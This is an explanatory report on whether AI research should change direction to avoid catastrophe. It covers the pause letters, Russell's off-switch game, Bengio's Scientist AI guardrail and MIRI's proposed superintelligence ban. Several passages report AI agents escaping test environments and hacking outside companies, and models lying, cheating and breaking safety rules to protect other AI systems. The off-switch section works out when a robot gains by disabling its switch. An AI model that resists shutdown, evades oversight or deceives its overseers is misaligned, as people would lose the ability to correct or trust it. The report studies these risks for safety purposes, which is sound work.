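# Should AI researchers change the direction of their field to avoid catastrophe, even at great cost to society?

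## The question and how it arose

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as translating, planning or writing software. Some AI researchers believe their field is heading for catastrophe and should change what it works on, even if society loses a great deal as a result. Others would slow part of the work, or move people and money from one kind of research to another. Still others would carry on and fix problems as they appear. They disagree about facts at least as much as about values: how likely a disaster is, whether different research would make it less likely, who could make that choice, and what everyone else would lose by it.

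### The field and its terms

The AI research community consists of the people who do and direct AI research in universities, companies and public institutes. About 258,000 English-language AI publications appeared in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field. Universities produced 68 percent of them, government institutions about 12 percent and companies a little over 11 percent. But companies built 87 of the 95 models from 2025 that the research group Epoch AI judged notable for record performance, historical importance or heavy citation. Universities built one, and OpenAI alone released 19. NeurIPS (2025), the field's largest conference, reported 21,575 submissions and nearly 22,000 technical reviewers. No academy or council directs all these people, and "the field" can mean either the many who publish or the far fewer who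 build the most capable systems, at what are now known as frontier companies.

A field's research agenda consists of the problems it chooses to work on, the methods it uses, and what it counts as success. Redirecting a field means deliberately changing that agenda, whether by adopting new aims or methods, halting or slowing one line of work, or dividing effort differently. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Much safety research concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

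In this report, catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death or worse, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Other writers define it differently. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the subject, covers only risks at least comparable to extinction in moral weight. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who has campaigned for a pause in AI development, includes much more in *The Pause Letter* (2024), which lists misinformation, mass unemployment, terrorists with biological weapons and power in the hands of a few. The definition matters because a sacrifice that looks reasonable for avoiding extinction may look absurd for avoiding a bad industrial accident.

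Social cost is what society as a whole loses when the field changes direction, whether in lives, income, knowledge, security or freedom. It includes the harm to a patient who waits five more years for a drug that AI would have helped find, and to a country that slows down while its rivals do not.

### From Russell's lectures to 2026

Burden et al. trace the worry that AI could cause a catastrophe to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Such a machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". For decades this remained speculation. In the 2000s the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded a small institute to build safe advanced AI, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument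 more carefully. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then brought it to a wide audience. The title is the usual word for AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

Around 2015 Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, took up the argument. In the abstract for a talk at CERN, *The Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he acknowledged that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed the warnings then appearing in the newspapers, but answered that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required". Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported on a public lecture at Cambridge in which he made the same case. In a talk at Stanford, *Provably beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) repeated the sentence from the CERN abstract and added the technical idea behind it, that machines should be uncertain about what people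 want instead of pursuing whatever objective someone has written down.

The call led to a new research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, under Russell. In August 2016 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.6 million over five years to launch it (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, 2016). The charity adviser Founders Pledge gives the centre's goal as developing the means to "reorient the general thrust of AI research" (*Center for Human-Compatible AI*). Creating one centre fell far short of reorienting the field, but it gave the idea a permanent place in academia.

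Researchers found it much easier to agree on a milder proposal. On 11 January 2015, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed an open letter, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. The text appears in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter recommended more research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are "robust and beneficial" and came with a list of problems to start on, but it did not ask anyone to stop their work. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including the founders of DeepMind and three of the best-known neural network researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. *AI Magazine* printed the text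 at the end of the year as a letter from Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015).

The entrepreneur Elon Musk soon announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes the subsequent call for proposals as an important step for a "nascent" field. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced that by July the Future of Life Institute had picked 37 research teams to share about $7 million. Safety research grew from almost nothing. Capabilities research grew too, for a reason the signers had given in the letter: once AI methods earn money, even a small gain in performance is worth large sums, which draws in more investment.

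On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a second, more urgent letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers, eventually more than 31,000, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not agree. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signers said they did not want to pause AI development in general. They wanted the research that continued to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and aligned, so the letter proposed redirecting research as well as delaying some of it.

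The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others objected that the letter emphasized futuristic scenarios over harms that AI was already causing, while Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. No general pause took place. Six months later, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, found that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of the technology. After a year, Aguirre wrote that the developers had, if anything, accelerated, and concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside.

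The other public letter of that year, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023), the signers included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement doesn't specify what researchers should do differently, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training larger models. Its drafters wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to see how many colleagues shared them.

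Governments acted in the following months. Aguirre's review mentions a US executive order on safety testing, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU's AI Act. The two letters came out ten weeks apart, in a year when AI was in the news anyway, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the government action either letter caused.

The question became pressing in 2026 because AI systems had begun to do AI research. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest model had helped to train itself. Later that year, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. The end point of that process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design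 and train better successors with little human work. Good had speculated about this, and it was now part of OpenAI's plans. If those plans succeed, people who want a different research agenda will have less time to argue for one and fewer human researchers to carry it out.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that pursue a goal through their own sequence of actions) had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* covered a petition by AI company employees for the means to slow down. By September Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the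 AI race*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who had signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student, now saw a meaningful risk of "irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow development (Daily Sabah, *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future*, 2026).

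The people raising the alarm know AI systems better than almost anyone. Several also run or work for companies that benefit when the public thinks AI is powerful. Their alarm deserves attention as testimony, but it doesn't measure the risk.

### Four answers

Russell proposes rebuilding AI on different principles. In his view, the field defines a good system wrongly, and doing more safety work while keeping that definition will not fix the problem.

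Another group of proposals would halt or slow one line of research and leave the rest alone. It includes the pause letter and a 2025 statement from the same institute, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A milder version is pacing, in which developers limit how fast capabilities advance.

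Supporters of the 2015 letter want to keep the field's aims and methods but put more people and money into safety. Some go further and propose differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

The remaining answer is to keep the present direction and fix problems as they turn up. People can hold this view and still think AI could cause harm. In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing the release of a model for safety reasons, Anthropic held that it did not need to pause its own most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei called for a slowdown less than a month later, so one company can draw on two of these answers within a short period.

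### The argument for redirecting

Advocates of the first three answers rely, mostly without setting it out, on an argument with four premises:

1. The present research agenda carries a substantial risk of catastrophe that ordinary correction will not remove.
2. A changed agenda would lower that risk appreciably.
3. The AI research community can make the change, and the change would hold.
4. Society would lose less by the change than the harm it averts.

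If all four are true, the community should redirect its work. Each can fail separately.

Engineers usually make a technology safe through ordinary correction: something breaks, people notice and repair it, and regulators or courts push those who are slow to act. Premise 1 is false if the present agenda carries little risk, or if the risk is large but failures come early enough, and are small enough, for repair to keep up. Good's proviso about docility is the reason to doubt that they will, since a system able to resist correction might allow its makers only one attempt. The available probabilities are personal estimates, with no record of past extinctions to check them against. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving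 systems despite safety risk*.

Premise 2 fails if any very capable AI would be dangerous however it was built, if the danger lies mainly in how people choose to use the technology, or if work that stops in one place resumes elsewhere with less care. Each proposed change also needs its own support. A good case for Russell's principles is not evidence that a six-month pause would have helped, and the pause would have helped only if the laboratories had produced worthwhile safety rules by the end of it.

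Premise 3 has two parts, and the figures on who publishes and who builds bear on the first. University researchers could change most of the literature without affecting the most capable models. The companies face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted an AI researcher named Marks, who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The second part concerns how long a change would last. One that lasted only two years may or may not be worth having. The failure of the 2023 pause is weak evidence against premise 3, because an open letter requested the pause and nothing enforced it.

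A little arithmetic helps with premise 4. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe under the present agenda and *q* the probability under a changed one that holds. Let *r* be the chance that the change does hold, *H* the harm of the catastrophe and *C* the expected social cost. Then, assuming that a change which collapses leaves the risk at *p*, redirecting is worth its price when

*C* < *r* × (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

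Suppose the change has a 50% chance of lasting and, if it lasts, would cut the risk by one percentage point. If the catastrophe is the death of all eight billion people now alive, the right-hand side is 40 million lives. If it is a disaster that kills ten million, the right-hand side is 50,000 lives. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions because they mean different things by "catastrophe". Premise 4 is false whenever the cost to society exceeds that product, and a pause that delayed important medicines for long enough could cause a great many deaths. Some philosophers would also object to multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous harm.

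People who reject premise 1 usually want to keep the field's present direction. Those who accept it but reject premise 3 tend, like Aguirre, to ask governments to do what researchers cannot.

### The field's choice and one researcher's

All four premises concern the community, and a conclusion about what the community should do does not settle what any member should do alone. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that the company and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Fortune (2026) reported. An employer can usually replace someone who resigns. But a resignation may also draw attention to the danger, or end a person's part in work that he or she thinks wrong, and either can be reason enough to leave even if the field never changes direction. Another researcher might accept the whole argument and stay, believing that safety work inside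 a frontier company does more good than resigning, while pressing for an agreement that binds every company at once.

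## Rebuilding AI on different principles

Russell calls for a reorientation because he thinks the field has been building the wrong kind of machine, and that improving it makes the problem worse. The neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio reached a similar conclusion in a different way, and he proposes a different machine.

### The standard model

Early AI researchers had to decide what would count as intelligence. Some tried to copy human thinking, but Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that the field settled on an idea from philosophy and economics, that rational people choose whatever actions they expect to serve their objectives best. Russell calls the result the standard model of AI: people define an objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner receives a destination and the travel time for each stretch of road, and finds the fastest route. A reinforcement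 learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a numerical reward and learns to collect as much of it as possible. Control engineers, statisticians and economists set up their problems the same way.

The standard model works well when someone can state the objective completely, as in Go, where the rules define winning, but almost nobody can do this elsewhere. A hospital that wanted a machine to recommend treatments would have to specify in advance how much patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers cared about every possible outcome. If the machine is weak, an incomplete objective is a nuisance, because the machine does something silly and an engineer has to rewrite the objective. A more capable machine satisfies the same objective in ways its makers never imagined, which may include stopping them from interfering. Russell concludes that the standard model, "despite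 all its achievements, is a mistake".

This is his case for the first premise of the argument for redirecting AI research. People ordinarily need to be able to interrupt a machine to correct it, and a capable enough machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent that.

The diagnosis fits today's leading models less well than it fits a route planner. Developers don't write down an objective for a chatbot to pursue in the world. They train it to continue human text and then reward the answers that raters like, so whatever objective it ends up with is implicit in billions of numerical settings. This is hardly a defense of the standard model, since an objective that nobody can read is harder to correct than a badly written one. But it makes Russell's remedy harder to apply, because a language model has no line of code that states its objective and that an engineer could replace, as a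 planning program does.

### A machine that is uncertain what people want

In Russell's alternative, the machine's only purpose is to achieve what people want, and it starts out uncertain what that is. It learns from human behaviour, including choices, commands, permissions and even the things people leave undone. The formal version is an assistance game, in which a human and a robot are both scored by the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. The robot begins with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities as the game goes on. Because the human knows the robot is there and may try to teach it, the robot should consider that some of what it sees may be teaching rather than ordinary behaviour.

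If a machine could never learn more about the objective, its uncertainty would make no difference, because it could average the possible objectives and pursue the result as if it were certain. Asking, waiting and accepting correction become useful once it can learn more.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out, in the simplest case, when a machine would let a person turn it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist even if it has no instinct for survival because, as co-author Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

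In their game, the robot has one possible action and doesn't know its value to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the robot waits, and the human allows the action only when it is good, the bad case becomes 0 instead of −10, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot gains 3 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

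People make mistakes, though. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10 = 7 − 10*e*.

If the human errs 10 percent of the time, the robot's expected payoff from deferring is 6, still better than acting at once. At 30 percent it is 4, the same as acting at once. If the human errs more often than that, the robot expects to do better by disabling the switch.

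The 30 percent is no accident: it is the robot's own chance of being wrong. For any confidence *p* of at least one half, the advantage of waiting works out at 10 × (1 − *p* − *e*), so the robot defers only to a human who errs less often than it would by acting alone. The more confident the robot, the more reliable the human has to be:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate at which the advantage is gone |
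|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The last row shows the standard model, in which the robot is certain of its objective. This robot gains nothing by waiting for a human, even one who never errs, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting.

A robot is sometimes right not to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child turn it off. But a robot that is wrongly sure of what people want will also refuse to defer, by the same reasoning. A machine's confidence should rise as it learns more about people, and people may make more mistakes if it proposes things that nobody can follow. Both changes weaken the reason to defer, and both become more likely as machines become more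 capable. A defender of the design can reply, correctly within the model, that a machine with good grounds for being 99.9 percent sure of what we want ought to overrule a confused human. But people outside the model have no independent way to tell whether the machine's grounds are good.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the calculations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had another source, it might disable the off switch, use that source to learn more, and only then decide whether to act.

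The original analysis also assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human error follows one particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and the human's irrationality. However, the game still consists of a single decision.

Russell lists other problems a working system would have to solve. People often act against their own preferences, and a machine that assumed they never did would conclude, from watching someone lose at chess, that the loser had wanted to lose. Different people want different things. Preferences also change over time, and a machine built to satisfy them might gradually change them to make them easier to satisfy. He presents these problems as a research programme, which was far from complete in 2022.

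### Intelligence without goals

Russell's machine is still an agent, though an unusually deferential one. In 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, questioned whether advanced AI had to be an agent. In an online essay, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he observed that the usual arguments for catastrophe concern systems that pursue goals, and that nothing forces people to build such systems. A standard reply was that any sufficiently intelligent system must act as if it were maximizing something. Shah answered in a companion piece that this is true of every possible behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches, so it cannot be used to predict whether a system will seek power. He accepted that people have economic reasons to want goal-directed machines, and the essay did not say what to build instead.

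Bengio too wants a machine without goals, and he has a design for one, called Scientist AI. He, Cohen and colleagues first described it at length in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In an October 2026 letter in Transformer, he asked researchers at the frontier companies to leave if they put safety first.

The starting point is an account of how deceptive agents arise, which Bengio restated in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in September 2026, after agents had escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. Companies first train a model to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. The people who wrote it were pursuing goals, and the model learns the patterns of that pursuit along with the grammar and the facts. Companies then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems that a computer can check, successful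 completion of tasks with software tools, and behaviour approved by human raters or by AI systems trained to predict their judgments.

Training an AI on human approval doesn't reliably make it honest, because raters often score flattering answers above true ones and reward tricks they don't notice. Training can also favour staying in operation and gaining control, even if nobody asked for them, because they help with almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a system whose goals conflict with those of its overseers does best by hiding the conflict while it is weaker than they are.

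Bengio presents all this as hypotheses, which are hard to separate because every leading model has gone through both stages. One observation favours imitation as part of the cause. *AI Safety* (2026) points to models that break safety rules to protect other AI systems. This behaviour doesn't seem to serve any goal a user had set, but it resembles loyalty to one's own kind, a common theme in human writing.

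### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues divide the system into two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by combining what the theories imply, so the answer reflects uncertainty about which theory is right.

*AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The numbers here are invented. One theory, with a probability of 90 percent, is that the patch is routine and has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a serious failure. The other, with a probability of 10 percent, is that some hospital's records depend on the old code and the chance of a serious failure is 50 percent. A system that used only the more probable theory would report a risk of 0.1 percent. Combining the two gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5 percent. If the people in charge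 had set a limit of 1 percent, a system that combined the theories would block the patch.

Scientist AI has attracted most attention as a guardrail, which estimates the harm from each action an agent proposes and stops the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues also foresee using it to help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, and later to help researchers build superintelligence more safely than agents could.

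The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the range of actions open to a system. Scientist AI is meant to have a great deal of intelligence, but as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible. Its training objective depends on a fixed body of data, so changing the world would not improve its score. Forecasts can also affect the world. A forecast that a candidate will win may help that candidate win, so a system scored on accuracy might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Scientist AI can remove this incentive by making its forecasts for an imagined world in which it does not exist.

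Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned the core of the design into a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Bengio's institute, LawZero, announced it on 2 July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The argument covers only the Predictor, the component that assigns probabilities to statements.

The Predictor's design depends mainly on two requirements, the first of which concerns its training data. A conventional model that reads "X" learns to write "X". The Predictor would instead receive the record "author A wrote X" and would have to judge separately whether X is true. It could then learn that people flatter, threaten and lie without learning to do so itself. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter as facts, and nearly everything else as something somebody said.

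Under the second requirement, consequence-invariant training, developers must never adjust or select a Predictor based on what happened after someone used its answers. They may not even choose between two saved versions by seeing which did better in the world. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, including its own answers, but no reward depends on which effects occur.

From these requirements, together with some further assumptions, the authors derive a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

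probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

A Predictor is dangerous here if it would leave the risk of some specified harm too high even with the guardrail in place. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors found among those that fit the data equally well, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share at most a thousandfold, the risk would be no more than one in a million.

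Those two figures are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The authors argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of danger, which are very unlikely to arise by chance, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards harm. The theorem assumes a limit on *C*. A sceptic will therefore focus on whether some habit that helps prediction also makes a system dangerous, because *C* could then be very large even if nobody had rewarded harm.

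The paper acknowledges that its bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions or several Predictors interacting, and that it doesn't fully solve the problem of getting a system to reveal what it knows. An auditor could inspect the system's verbal explanations, but its network might still contain beliefs that those explanations leave out.

### LawZero

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded, and started with US$30 million. By late August it had raised more than US$35 million, including a grant of undisclosed size from the Gates Foundation for benchmarks and algorithms, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025).

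In February 2026 the Canadian and German governments discussed working with LawZero and named its research as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On 16 September they committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero has said it chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressure, but the two governments have now promised it several times what it had raised by the previous summer. Canada's AI minister described the investment as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI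 capacity".

LawZero has raised funds, assembled a research team and published its theory, but there is less evidence of what it has built. The 2026 paper's safety and accuracy arguments both depend on the data step, which the paper leaves as a list of requirements with no completed algorithm. In July LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing from the chipmaker NVIDIA and called it essential to training and evaluating the core components at scale. The announcement describes work in progress, and neither it nor the paper reports tests of a complete Scientist AI.

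### What the field would give up

Russell wants researchers to rebuild every established area of AI, such as search, game playing, planning and reinforcement learning, without the assumption that the machine's objective is known. The field would also lose many of its measures of success, because a high score on a fixed objective is weak evidence that a machine serves people whose objectives it has to discover. Researchers would still aim to build general-purpose AI. Society would have to wait while the field was rebuilt, and the resulting machines would get somewhat less done because they would stop to ask permission.

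The gap between this programme and current practice has probably widened since Russell wrote. He thought it likely that the coming decade would bring a shift away from pure deep learning, towards systems made of separate parts with clear meanings in logic and probability. So far the leading companies have kept training very large networks by imitation and reward, and somebody would now have to rebuild those networks.

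Bengio's plan would keep more of the field's methods, including neural networks and large-scale computing. Bengio and colleagues expect additional computing to make Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, because it brings the system closer to the one correct solution of its training problem. But the field would stop pursuing the autonomous general agent, which the leading companies treat as the main goal, and the core system would not be trained to imitate human text or rewarded for real-world results. People would have to do many tasks that an agent could have done for them.

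A company could also make a smaller change by training agents exactly as before and adding Scientist AI as a guardrail. *AI Safety* treats it in roughly this way, as one component alongside independent verification and operational controls. Companies are most likely to adopt this version because the field would give up very little. But the agents would remain in place, so safety would depend on the guardrail detecting danger in the plans of systems that may be very good at disguising it.

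Shah's argument asks researchers to give up only an assumption. Since he recommended no particular replacement, there is no cost to estimate.

### Will anyone buy it?

Companies build agents because customers will pay to have work done. Russell estimates that general-purpose AI that could give everyone a comfortable standard of living would be worth $13.5 quadrillion in present value, and in the future he describes, robots and software build, cook and teach. A machine that only answers questions would capture less of this value. If it were worth even slightly less to its owner than an agent, the companies' prisoner's dilemma would arise here too.

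Bengio and colleagues reply that many of the most valuable benefits of AI, especially in medicine and science, come from understanding, which doesn't require agency. This argument is plausible for research but much weaker for a business that wants software to handle its accounts. They also hope that countries will find it easier to agree on restricting dangerous systems once a safe one can supply much of what people want. That could well be true, but the safe system would have to exist before the agreement, and the argument is about governments and gives no company a reason to go first.

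This objection applies less to Russell's proposal because his machines do act. He also expects industry to favour strict standards early on, since one company's disaster would hurt all the others. But a customer comparing two agents would see one agent's repeated requests for permission as a defect until something went wrong.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Turning a goalless predictor into an agent takes very little skill. Someone asks it which action would best achieve a goal, takes that action, reports the result and asks again. A short program can repeat this loop indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues describe the procedure themselves and warn that people might use it for military or economic purposes. To prevent this, they would rely on guardrails, security around the system, and law.

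The better reply from Bengio and colleagues is that their design, if it works, would prevent anyone from building a dangerous agent by accident. Nobody knows which goals training has produced in an ordinary agent. Their design instead puts any goal in separate code that an auditor can read, and the Predictor checks the code's proposed actions. Preventing such accidents would be a large gain, because the scenarios that worry Bengio most begin with goals that no one chose.

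It offers little protection against someone who does mean to, because a better predictor makes a better agent once the guardrail is removed. Russell concedes that his own proposal has the same weakness. A villain could "remove the safety catch", and Russell sees no grounds for optimism in the world's record against malicious software. Both proposals would therefore still need someone to control who may run these systems and how, which brings back the third premise's question of whether a change of direction would hold.

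### Theory and scale

None of the leading models was built on either set of principles. The off-switch results concern one robot, one human and one decision, and the Scientist AI theorem depends on key quantities that nobody has measured. The methods both men want to replace have already produced systems capable enough to alarm them. A researcher deciding whether to switch is therefore comparing methods that work with a proposal, and good proposals in AI have often disappointed once built.

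Nobody has spent comparable sums on the alternatives, so the lack of a demonstration is little evidence about whether one is possible. LawZero's new funding should help settle the question, and researchers can run useful tests before building a full-sized system. For example, Bengio and colleagues assume that a Predictor which learns to separate truth from assertion in science will still do so in subjects where the data contain almost nothing but assertions. They say this needs checking. Testing a small model could show whether the assumption fails, though success would be weaker evidence about a very capable model.

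Time is the harder part of the problem. In 2022, Russell thought general-purpose AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, which left room to rebuild the field one area at a time. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues chose to develop short-term and long-term solutions in parallel because they didn't know how long they had. If companies succeed in handing AI research over to AI before either design is ready, the new systems will be built on the old principles. Anyone who wants the field rebuilt therefore has a reason to want work on the current approach to slow down in the meantime.

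## Halting or slowing the research that leads to superintelligence

People disagree about how much the work should slow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, wants governments to stop everything that leads towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Amodei and many employees of the frontier companies want to carry on, but slowly enough for safety research to keep up. Although the two sides agree about the danger more than one might expect, they disagree about whether anyone can learn to handle it while the work continues.

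### MIRI's case for stopping

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024), the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods. The argument has five steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
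4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

The first step relies on how quickly AI has surpassed humans at other skills. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without seeing any human games. MIRI expects much the same in science and strategy. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. An AI that can do research can also improve itself, as Good foresaw.

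Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), four members of MIRI's governance team, give reasons for the next three in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Models can complete longer and longer tasks on their own, which means they are getting better at pursuing goals. But no engineer can write a particular goal into a trained model by hand. Companies have failed at much easier versions of the problem. Despite developers' efforts, users can still trick leading models into producing forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users. A superintelligence with its own goals might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

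Sceptics have their strongest case against the third step. A model that cheats to get a better score shows that its developers have imperfect control over it, but it is still quite different from a model whose goals would lead it to get rid of people. MIRI replies that the hardest problems will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, so success with weaker systems proves little. If MIRI is right, neither it nor its critics can settle the question with experiments on today's models.

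Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction is reason enough to stop, even for people who don't expect it to happen. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least that probability to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also note that Amodei himself has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. In the nuclear industry, governments require strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

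### What a ban would look like

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes lifting a ban depend on both scientific consensus and public support. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it. Either condition could be met without the other. The drafters did not specify who would judge when scientists had reached a consensus, or how many dissenters would be enough to keep the ban in place.

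A month later Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement to show what such a prohibition would involve. The United States and China would lead it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up within perhaps a couple of years.

The central rule limits how much arithmetic goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations with decimal numbers.

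| Computing used to train a model | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

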